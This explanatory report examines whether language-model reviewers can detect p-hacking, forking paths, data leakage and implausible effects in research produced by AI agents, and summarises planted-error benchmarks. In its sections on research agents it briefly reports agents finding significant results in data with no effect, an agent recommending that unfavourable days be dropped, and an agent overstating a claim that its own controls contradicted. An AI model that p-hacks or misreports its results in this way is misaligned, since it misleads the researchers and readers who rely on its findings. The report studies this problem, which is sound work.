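# Can language models reliably detect statistical flaws in AI-generated research?

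## Statistical flaws and what it means to detect them

Language models can now propose a hypothesis, write and run the code that tests it, and draft a paper on the result. A research agent is a language model that does this with tools and little human help. Research agents produce more than people can read, so researchers and publication venues have begun to use other language models to look for mistakes. A reviewer model is a language model used for this purpose, alone or inside a larger system.

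Statistical flaws are often harder to see than mistakes such as a table whose percentages add up to 110, because a paper with a serious statistical flaw can look just like a paper without one. The four kinds that matter here are p-hacking, forking paths, data leakage and implausible effects. P-hacking and forking paths both distort the p-value, which researchers in much of empirical science use to decide whether a result counts.

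### P-values and repeated testing

To calculate a p-value, researchers start from a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment has no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs, given that hypothesis and the other assumptions of their statistical model. Suppose patients on a new drug recover two days sooner than patients on a placebo, with p = 0.03. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large would turn up in about 3% of such trials. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, Wasserstein and Lazar warn that the p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, nor the probability that chance alone produced the data.

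The threshold does carry a guarantee. If the null hypothesis is true and the researcher fixed the test in advance, a significant result appears at most 5% of the time. But the guarantee covers one test. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, imagine a laboratory that compares the activity of 20 genes between patients and a control group. If no gene truly differs, each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing, and for independent tests these chances multiply:

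P(no significant result in 20 tests) = 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

P(at least one significant result) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

So the laboratory has about a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. With 100 tests, the chance is above 99%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 genes would need a p-value below 0.0025.

Tests on the same data are rarely independent, and correlation between them lowers the chance of at least one false positive. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated researchers who measured ten uncorrelated outcomes and reported whichever reached significance. The false positive rate rose to roughly 40%, and it rose less when the outcomes were correlated. Corrections for multiple testing are rare in some literatures. *Hypothetico‐Deductive Reasoning in Direct Oral Anticoagulant Trial Meta‐Analyses*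 applied the formula for independent tests to published pooled analyses of blood-thinner trials. The median analysis ran 10 tests, which gives a nominal 40% chance of at least one false positive, and only two analyses described any correction. That 40% is not the chance that a given conclusion is false.

P-hacking exploits this arithmetic. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head et al., 2015) defines it as collecting or selecting data or analyses until nonsignificant results become significant. For example, an analyst finds that a new web page raises sales with p = 0.12, drops two slow days from the data, gets p = 0.04, and reports only the second p-value.

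P-hacking need not be fraud. Stefan and Schönbrodt, who catalogue 12 ways of doing it, point out that researchers can justify each choice to themselves after the fact. The consequences can still be large. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, whose findings on plate size and eating shaped public policy until investigators showed that the group had sliced and reanalysed its data until effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 of its papers. A Bonferroni correction would not have helped a reader, because it requires knowing how many tests were run.

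### Forking paths

A p-value can be misleading even when every test is counted. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this can happen when an analyst runs only one test, in good faith.

An analysis applies a test T to data y, using a set of choices φ about whom to exclude, how to code the answers, and which groups to compare. A researcher who settles φ before seeing the data computes T(y; φ), and the guaranteed 5% limit on false positives holds. A researcher who fishes tries many versions and reports the best, T(y; φ_best(y)). Gelman and Loken think most of the trouble comes from an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs only one analysis but would have made different choices if the data had been different.

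In the simplest case, an analyst plots the data, sees that a pattern looks stronger among men than among women, and tests it only among men. Had it looked stronger among women, the analyst would have tested only women. Suppose there is no effect in either group, and the groups are equally large and equally noisy. The single test is then significant whenever a test of either group would have been, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95^2, or nearly 10%, rather than 5%.

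Real studies have many more forks. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test framed around health care, and Republicans to do better on one framed around the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide where to cut a seven-point scale of party identification and what to do with independents. One scientific hypothesis therefore corresponds to many statistical ones, and a researcher who has glanced at the data can choose among them without realising they have searched. Gelman adds in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices* (2018) that choices made while cleaning the data matter as much as choices of test.

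Gelman and Loken argue that analyses a researcher never ran still matter, even if it seems unfair to fault someone for them. A p-value measures how often results this extreme would arise over repeated samples that were never drawn, so computing it correctly requires knowing how the researcher would have analyzed those samples.

Researchers also reply that they had only one hypothesis. Psychologists who found that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink gave this reply. Gelman and Loken accept it, but note that the study counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. A very similar study, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, excluded the other days, and also found a significant result.

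Forking paths do not prove a finding false. Gelman and Loken treat such papers as exploratory, and they accept that the problem shrinks where real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is accurate. The flaw is harder to detect than p-hacking, which leaves abandoned analyses, because its only trace may be a plot that the analyst looked at before choosing the test.

### Data leakage and implausible effects

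Data leakage is a flaw in machine learning research, where the usual evidence for a claim is a model's score on test data held back from training. It occurs when information that should be available only at the final test enters training or model selection. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) cite a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images and had images of the same patient in both the training and the test data. The model was therefore tested on patients it had already seen in training, although the study's claim was about new patients.

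Leakage can also occur when a model uses a variable that reveals the outcome, such as when a model that predicts high blood pressure has access to whether the patient takes drugs for it. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reports of leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 fields, and they regard that as a lower bound.

An implausible effect is a result that is impossible given the design, or far larger than the design could credibly produce. Arithmetic alone can show that some results are impossible. For example, if ten people answer a question on a whole-number scale, a paper cannot correctly report their exact average as 3.47, because the average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place.

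Detecting a result that is possible but not believable takes outside knowledge. Gelman and Loken discuss a study in which women's voting intentions moved by about 20 percentage points over the menstrual cycle. Polling shows that very few people change their vote during a presidential campaign, so noise is a much more likely explanation than a real effect.

Such numbers often result from selection. A small, noisy study can reach significance only if it overestimates the effect. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives an example in which the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and the study has a 10% chance of detecting it. The significant estimates then average about 3.5 times the true effect in size. Noise accounts for some of that exaggeration, since the ratio is 1.4 even with no filter on significance, but the filter accounts for most of it.

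### Research agents and their reviewers

Research agents make all the choices that can introduce these flaws. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work of most such systems into four stages: generating hypotheses, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. In the experimental stage, according to *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), an agent works much like a human analyst. It opens the data files, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on an estimate to report. The user may specify a full design or only say "find me something interesting". An agent that inspects the data before settling on an analysis has already entered the garden of forking paths, even if it does not search for a favourable result. When prompted for a compelling finding, four frontier agents reported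 significant results on 54% to 98% of simulated datasets that contained no effects.

Reviewer models vary more in design. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared twelve. The simplest was one language model with a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report. The most elaborate was their own system, Skepthical, which checks equations with computer algebra, runs code on the paper's numbers and retrieves the works it cites. The material a reviewer receives may matter as much as its design. Luo and colleagues note that most AI reviewers are given only the finished paper. Without the research trace, which consists of the logs, code, intermediate results and abandoned runs behind the paper, a reviewer has to infer from the paper which analyses were tried.

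Stefan and Schönbrodt chose their simulation settings on the assumption that researchers do not automate p-hacking with a script, but research agents make such automation quick and cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fit 100 candidate models to a dataset and pick one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. When the subject of the experiment is itself an AI system, testing one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and there are thousands of defensible configurations to choose from, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026).

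Commercial use shows the same pattern. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) concerns agents that help companies compare two versions of a product. Analyst time no longer limits the search, and in some sessions the agent itself recommended dropping readings from unfavourable days.

The other worry is that agents can produce research faster than people can check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had groups of coding agents work on optimisation theory and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers estimate would take months to review. The researchers had checked only part of this output, and found no major scientific error in that part. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, adds that science corrects itself over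 months to decades, through failed replications and retractions, while an agent can generate and evaluate hundreds or thousands of hypotheses before that happens.

### Measuring a reviewer

Four quantities describe how well a reviewer does, and published work often mixes them up. In an invented example, a reviewer model reads 100 papers, 20 of which contain p-hacking. It flags 15 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound ones, with one flag per flagged paper.

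| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all reviewed items that contain the flaw | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Detection rate (recall) | Share of real or planted flaws that the reviewer identifies | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags | 8 of 80, or 10% |
| False-flag share | Share of the reviewer's flags that are wrong | 8 of 23, or about 35% |

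The same eight mistakes give a rate of 10% or 35% depending on the denominator, and the gap widens as the flaw gets rarer. "False-positive rate" can mean either rate. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for what this report calls the false-flag share.

Computing a detection rate requires knowing where the flaws are, so most tests use errors that the experimenters plant themselves. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity, from a number that is off in the second decimal place to percentages that sum to more than 100. A panel of three language models then decided whether each review had found each error. They also ran every reviewer on copies with no planted errors. Real papers contain mistakes of their own, so a flag on such a copy may be correct, and a separate check sorted the right flags from the wrong ones.

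A single detection rate can also leave unclear which task the reviewer performed. The easiest task is noticing that something is wrong. A reviewer that calls an effect "surprisingly large" has done this but given the reader little to act on.

Naming the flaw means saying what went wrong and where, for instance that the analyst excluded two days of data after seeing the results. A reviewer can notice a flaw and still not name it in the review. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests a reviewer model on papers with one planted error each, counts a detection only if the final review lists the error among the paper's weaknesses. In some of the failures, the model had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

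Judging whether the flaw undermines the conclusion is a separate task. Miao and colleagues asked their reviewers whether there was an error serious enough that the reported estimate should not be trusted. People also find this hard. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, reading the same summaries, reached an agreement score of only 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The task may have no clear set of correct answers, which is one reason benchmarks tend to use errors that are objective and easy to locate.

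A paper can also pass every mechanical check and still make a claim its results don't support. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer model re-ran the code behind each research agent's first draft and reproduced the reported numbers every time. In one draft, the agent credited an improvement in prediction to embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, although its own control runs with scrambled embeddings had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule beforehand for qualifying the claim in such a case, but didn't follow it in the abstract. The reviewer caught this, and the revised paper withdrew the claim.

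### What "reliably" would require

A reliable reviewer misses few flaws and raises few false alarms. Neither measure means much alone; a model that flags every paper, for example, has a perfect detection rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each system found. The study did not measure false positives, so it is unknown whether the system that found the most errors also raised the most false alarms.

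How much a second reading helps also depends on whether the misses are random or systematic. If a model misses 30% of flaws at random, a second independent reading reduces the share missed to 9%. If the 30% are flaws of a kind that the model systematically misses, a second reading by the same model misses all of them again.

To be reliable, a model would also have to detect naturally occurring flaws as well as it detects planted ones. Litvak does not know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues say that their categories may not match the natural distribution. This uncertainty is greater for p-hacking and forking paths than for a swapped digit, because an experimenter can plant a swapped digit in a finished text, while a forking path depends on how the text was produced. Any measured rate also applies only to a particular model on a particular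 date, and newer models may do better.

A benchmark paper stays the same whatever its reviewer says, but an author under pressure to get a favourable verdict will revise until one comes, and a research agent can easily revise many times. The pressure can also start before review, with the person who wants the result. One user in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* asked the agent to investigate "if there are any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". A reviewer model given only the write-up would have the agent's reasons for removing the date but not the user's request.

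## How well models find errors planted in finished papers

Most tests of reviewer models use errors planted in finished papers. The reviewer has no logs, code or data, so these tests cover only flaws a reader could find in the paper itself. In three tests from 2026, the best single systems found roughly 70% to 80% of the planted errors, and several models together found more. It is much less clear how well models would find the errors that researchers and research agents actually make.

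### How a planted-error test works

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) started with 74 preprints from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A program scanned each paper's source file for passages where an error could be planted, such as an equation, a proof or a paragraph about an experiment. A language model then picked some of these passages, rewrote each one so that it was wrong, and explained how a careful reader could tell.

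The experimenter next has to make sure that the change is a real flaw. If a model changes a sample size from 50 to 60 and nothing else in the paper depends on it, no reviewer could detect the error. Nguyen and colleagues had a second model check that each edited passage made sense as text, that it was either wrong on its face or contradicted evidence in the paper that settled what it should say, and that the edit was more than a typo. They inserted the edits that passed, a median of 46 per paper.

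A reviewer model then read the altered papers and returned a list of comments, each with a quotation and an explanation. A comment counted as a detection if it quoted the altered passage and another model, acting as judge, found that it described the planted error. Without the judge, a comment that quoted the altered passage but criticized something else would also have counted.

Judge models seem to be good at this matching, though the evidence is limited. For a single astrophysics paper, one of the researchers in Zubeldia and colleagues' study repeated the judge panel's work by hand, without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel counted an error as detected and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

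### Reviewer designs

A structured prompt specifies what the model should check, unlike a one-sentence request for a review. Zubeldia and colleagues tried one of nearly 6,000 words and another of 471 words that only names four kinds of error and gives short examples.

These prompts give the model the whole paper at once. OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, instead reads a paper in passages of up to about 8,000 characters. With each passage, the model also sees the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations, assumptions and claims so far. It lists any problems it finds, and a separate call to the model adds the passage's new content to the summary. The summary lets the model notice, for example, that the use of a symbol on page 12 conflicts with its definition on page 3.

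Skepthical, the system by Zubeldia and colleagues, divides the work among specialist modules. In the module for numbers, two models from different companies separately list numerical statements in the paper, with the exact words around each number. A program keeps only the statements that appear on both lists. A third model re-reads each quoted passage to confirm the number. For these statements, the language models only select what to check, and ordinary Python code checks the arithmetic, for example by adding up a table row. Selection is the weak point, because when the module missed an error that another part of the system caught, it had never selected the statement in question.

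Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, falls somewhere in between because it can run code while it reviews a paper but is not required to.

### Results from 2025

Scores in 2025 were low. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on SPOT, a collection of 91 real errors that researchers had acknowledged in 83 of their own papers. OpenAI's o3 found the most, 21.1%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.1% and GPT-4.1 with 6.0%. The models were also inconsistent from one run to the next. Over four attempts, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once.

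*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 713 pairs of a machine learning paper and a planted error that undermines one of the paper's main claims. Models could return up to ten suspect passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its ten guesses 39.1% of the time and among its top three 19.2% of the time.

Xi and colleagues deliberately made these errors hard to find. They asked the model that had written each error to find it in the altered paper, and discarded every error it found. This filter kept only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote and 39% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. GPT-5's score of 39% on the remaining errors does not mean that it would have missed most ordinary errors.

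### Results from 2026

The best scores in 2026 were much higher, on different errors.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Best single system | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 preprints in eight fields | Median of 46 per paper (full set of 74) | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100, ten per paper | GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71% |
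| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177, up to four per copy | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180, four per copy | GPT-5.5, long structured prompt | 81.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues show that the same model finds more errors inside a reviewing system than with a single prompt. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors with a single prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 54.3% to 68.1%, and the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 31.0% to 55.8%. To limit costs, the researchers tested the two stronger models on only 24 of the 74 papers. They also left the models' reasoning modes off, which may have lowered the scores. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found only 26.5% of the errors, but it makes five to ten comments per paper, which can hardly cover 46 errors.

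In Litvak's June 2026 test, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors with high reasoning effort and 66 without it. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.8, also tested in June, found 52, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had found 60 in March. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors. Price was also a poor guide to performance. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer that costs about $50 per paper, found 57 errors, while GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper.

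In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, the choice of model mattered most. They gave the same one-sentence prompt to three frontier models, each the most capable its company offered. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. On the machine learning papers, the rates were 63.9%, 43.9% and 11.1%. The best and worst models were about 50 percentage points apart in both fields, so a researcher who has tried only one model knows little about what the others would find.

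Part of that gap comes from how much a model checks without being told to. The long structured prompt raised Gemini's detection rate to 37.3% in astrophysics and 51.1% in machine learning. It barely changed GPT-5.5's rate in astrophysics but raised it by 17 percentage points in machine learning. In Claude Code, where the model and tools stayed the same, the long prompt raised detection from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics. A difference in the run records may explain this increase: the agent read each paper and wrote its review when given the short prompt, but wrote and ran 21 Python scripts over the course of the test when given the long one.

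The 471-word prompt produced most of the same gain, so naming the kinds of error to look for may matter more than detailed instructions on how to look. In astrophysics, the 471-word prompt also produced many more false alarms. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports a similar effect in two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large. The models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% after a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper's statements.

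Skepthical's specialist modules added little overall. The system beat GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt by less than two points in each field, which is within the margin of error. Its clearest advantage was on misrepresented citations in astrophysics, where it found 46.7% and every other system found less than 30%. Skepthical has to open the cited papers, while Claude Code could have fetched them but never did. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

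### Pooling several models

Different models miss somewhat different errors, so several together find more than the best one alone. Nguyen and colleagues combined the detections of six models in OpenAIReview and reached a detection rate of 83.3%, 11.7 points above GPT-5.5. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the commercial systems brought this to 93. Running the same model three times in that test added nothing, which suggests the gain comes from using different models rather than from extra attempts.

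The gain is still far smaller than it would be if the misses were random. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the six models individually missed between 28% and 67% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, the shares would multiply:

0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 ≈ 0.007

Together, the six models missed 16.7% of the errors. They would have missed less than 1% if their misses had been independent. Some errors are hard for all six, and a seventh model of the same kind would probably miss most of those too.

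Reviewers that work in different ways may complement each other better. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Skepthical and Claude Code on numerical errors in astrophysics papers. Skepthical found 80% of the errors and Claude Code, with the long prompt, found 91%, and there was almost no correlation between the errors they caught. Together, they would have missed very few, although the comparison covers only 45 errors.

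Pooling also produces a lot to read. Litvak's best run made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 errors. The nine runs of general-purpose models in the published results made 3,211 comments in total, including duplicates.

### Errors in design and analysis

The overall rates mix statistical flaws with slips in equations and misquoted sources. Nguyen and colleagues report separate results for errors in experimental design and analysis:

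| Kind of planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design and analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small changes to equations and numbers | 45.8% | 47.3% |

The 85.2% is the highest rate in the table, but it is weaker evidence that models can detect p-hacking than it seems. The category also includes reversed cause and effect and misread results, such as calling a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence against the null hypothesis. The altered papers also disclose the planted p-hacking. In the example that Nguyen and colleagues give, the paper states that the researchers repeated an experiment with different random seeds and reported the best run.

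An edit could pass the checklist only if the text gave a reviewer some basis for seeing the flaw, so the result shows that GPT-5.5 usually recognises bad practice when a paper describes it. This is useful because some authors describe such choices without realising that they are a problem, but most p-hacking is not described in the paper.

Statistical mistakes are also easier to find when one sentence breaks a well-known rule. Alharbi planted claims such as a "significant" improvement with p = 0.08. Given only the text of each paper, Pixtral Large found about two thirds of these invalid statistical claims, its best result for any kind of error. Neither model found any sentence that reversed a trend in the paper's results, an error that a reviewer can catch only by comparing the sentence with evidence elsewhere in the paper.

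Zubeldia and colleagues found something similar in their category of general issues. The mildest errors are typos and small slips in notation. The middle level is the closest to what a reader of AI-generated research would worry about, and includes methods that do not match the results and references to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. On the machine learning papers, reviewers found on average 71% of the mild errors, 45% of the middle ones, and 81% of the blatant contradictions.

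None of this evidence covers experiments that were too weak to support their conclusions. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because such cases often have no clear right answer. Omissions are also hard to notice. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

### Newer models

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer the strongest models. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026) tested two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on a related task. The study pairs short experiment proposals, reconstructed from published machine learning papers, with copies in which one small edit introduces a flaw in the method. The model sees both versions and picks the sounder design.

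Models tend to favour one position over the other, so each pair appears twice, in opposite orders, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly both times. Guessing would score 25%. Opus 5 scored 77.9%, against about 43% for Opus 4.6. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the items and scored 79.6% on the rest.

A real reviewer has no flawless version of a proposal to compare it with. When the models rated each proposal separately, Opus 5 scored the sound version higher only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs overstates how well models would judge proposals in practice.

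In many of the wrong answers, the model identified the problem in its explanation but then excused it. One model preferred a design that leaked information because the proposal disclosed the leak. Others treated common practice as evidence that a method was sound. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one of the two designs contained a flaw. Reviewers of full papers likewise did better when a prompt told them what to check.

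### Why the scores do not form a single curve

Models have improved, and the gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 on the same test is better evidence of this than the rise from 21% on SPOT to 39% for GPT-5 and 71% to 81% in 2026. Those figures come from tests that differ too much to compare.

The people who build a test choose how hard it is, so a score depends on that choice as well as on the model. Litvak threw away a first set of errors because the models found them too easily, then made harder ones, partly by deleting text. Xi and colleagues removed errors that the model that wrote them could find, and Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had already solved.

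The benchmarks also differ in scoring. On SPOT, a model had to give both the location of an error and a matching description. Xi and colleagues gave credit for the right passage even without a correct explanation, but allowed only ten passages. Their benchmark has one error per paper, while the one by Nguyen and colleagues has a median of 46, so a reviewer that writes short reviews is bound to score badly there.

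Low scores continued past 2025. *ProReviewer* reports that a small model trained for reviewing identified 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the strongest alternative tested. These results and Alharbi's 12.1% came from smaller or older models and different errors, so plotting them by date would misleadingly suggest a collapse in performance.

### Planted and natural errors

Most planted errors are real errors. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one of the researchers audited a sample of 40 and judged 33 valid, two not errors, and five ambiguous. Nine of the sample's ten errors in experimental design and analysis were valid. For the benchmark by Xi and colleagues, two annotators checked each of 58 errors and accepted 57. Invalid errors can make a reviewer look worse than it is, since a good reviewer would ignore them. Some of the errors that all six pooled models missed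 may be invalid.

An audit like this cannot show whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to write the errors and another to screen them, so the errors may lean towards mistakes that language models easily notice. That would make the detection rates too high. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a similar warning about the contradictions that GPT-4.1 wrote for its benchmark.

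For *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark, experts in each field planted conceptual errors in research texts, and GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average. The same model found 56 to 60 of Litvak's 100 errors, which Claude helped to create. This comparison gives no sign that errors written by experts are much harder to find, but it is loose because the papers and the scoring differ.

Indirect evidence also suggests that models respond to real weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview on conference papers with no planted errors, using citations, awards and reviewers' scores as rough measures of quality. When a stronger paper was paired with a weaker one, GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time. This does not show that the comments identified what was wrong with the paper.

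SPOT is the most direct evidence because its errors are real, but they are not a fair sample of natural errors. Son and colleagues kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted and that a reader could identify from the paper alone. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated images. Only four concern statistical reporting, and two concern experimental set-up. A p-hacked paper would rarely qualify, since its authors would have to admit what they did and the evidence would have to be visible in the text.

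## P-hacking and forking paths that a paper does not reveal

A good reviewer model usually recognises p-hacking when the authors describe it, but researchers who p-hack rarely describe it. Suppose two teams test whether a supplement improves memory. One team plans and runs a single test and gets p = 0.03. The other runs twenty tests on different outcomes and reports only the one with p = 0.03. If the supplement does nothing, the first team had a 3% chance of a p-value that low. The second team's chance of getting at least one was 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%, if its tests were independent.

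The second result is much less trustworthy than the first, but if the second team leaves out the other nineteen tests, the two papers can be identical word for word.

### Why a more capable reader does not help

Bayes' rule gives the effect of reading a paper on the odds that its authors p-hacked:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | p-hacked) / P(text | one planned test)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If teams that p-hacked to reach p = 0.03 would write the same text as teams that reached it without p-hacking, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A reader who thinks 30% of such papers are p-hacked should still give this one a 30% chance after reading it, however carefully.

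Any reviewer that receives identical texts for p-hacked and sound papers will flag both equally often. If it flags 40% of the p-hacked papers, it also flags 40% of the sound ones, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. A more capable model can't do better, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need.

Rerunning the reported analysis may not reveal p-hacking either. Thomas and colleagues imagine a researcher who uses a language model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after an intervention. The researcher rewords the prompt until an effect appears and reports only that prompt. Rerunning it on the same model may give a similar result, because the researcher chose the prompt for producing that result.

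In practice, p-hacked papers and sound ones are seldom identical, and any feature that is more common in p-hacked papers moves the likelihood ratio away from 1. For example, the authors may mention that they tried several outcomes, or exclude participants over 62 without giving a reason. Evidence from outside the paper can move the ratio much further, such as a registered plan of what the authors meant to test or a research trace of the analyses they ran.

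With forking paths, authors who chose their test after seeing the data can truthfully write that they ran one test and reported everything they measured. Readers can distinguish them from authors who planned the test in advance only with evidence of when the test was chosen.

### The statements that Litvak deleted

One of the seven deletions that every system missed in Litvak's benchmark comes close to undisclosed p-hacking. Litvak removed one paper's disclosures about preregistration and its statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors measured many things and reported the one that worked. None of the systems, which Litvak ran between March and June 2026, raised the possibility.

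Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask whether there were unreported measures. That seems right, but the absence of a statement that all measures were reported is weak evidence of p-hacking. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of sound papers and 10% of p-hacked papers include such a statement. It is then missing from 60% of sound papers and 90% of p-hacked ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A reader who started at a 20% chance of p-hacking should move to about 27%. A reviewer model that alleged p-hacking on this basis would usually be wrong, so it should ask the authors for the statement instead.

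Other deletions in the benchmark removed information that readers need to assess the analysis. In one paper, Litvak cut a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis requires, and in another, the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main outcome. A reviewer can notice such gaps only by knowing what the paper should contain.

### Whether models notice what is missing

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much easier version of this task. They gave each model an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were number sequences, poems and sets of code changes from GitHub. If the original sequence was 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy was 117, 125, 129, the correct answer was 121. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that the model lists with the share of its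 listed lines that are missing, so a model that copied out the whole document would score badly even though it listed every missing line.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes. Inserted lines were much easier to find. Three of the models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss gaps because the attention mechanism, which lets them draw on earlier parts of a text, has nothing to attend to there. When they put a placeholder at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

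Newer models have nearly solved parts of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) includes a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored almost 99 on poetry and 100 on number sequences. On code changes, it scored 23 with one prompt and 45 with another. These scores were low because of false alarms. The model found more than 90% of the missing lines with either prompt, but also listed many that were not missing. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the researchers split the material into small batches after a first full run went badly.

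In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on contracts, code changes and maths problems. They describe the models' scores for finding omissions as still far from the maximum, even on undamaged text. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

But a high score on AbsenceBench would not show that a model can detect omissions in research papers, because a reviewer has no original to compare a paper with. AbsenceBench provides both versions of a text, so an ordinary file-comparison program can find every missing line.

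A study of medical notes comes closer to real reviewing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave language models the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note based on it. Some notes lacked a fact from the transcript, and others contained an added or altered one. The researchers tested eight reviewer setups and measured how often each scored the flawed note below a correct version, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Doctors in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be particular to models.

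Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several answers did not help much. Detection improved more when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, instead of being asked whether anything was missing. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the correct notes. Another still caught only 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

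A reviewer of research can also use a list to check whether a paper includes the number of exclusions, the rule for ending data collection and a statement about unreported measures. This would probably have caught the deletion that Litvak's systems missed. But the list contains only what papers in general should report, so it can't include the nineteen tests that one particular team ran and dropped.

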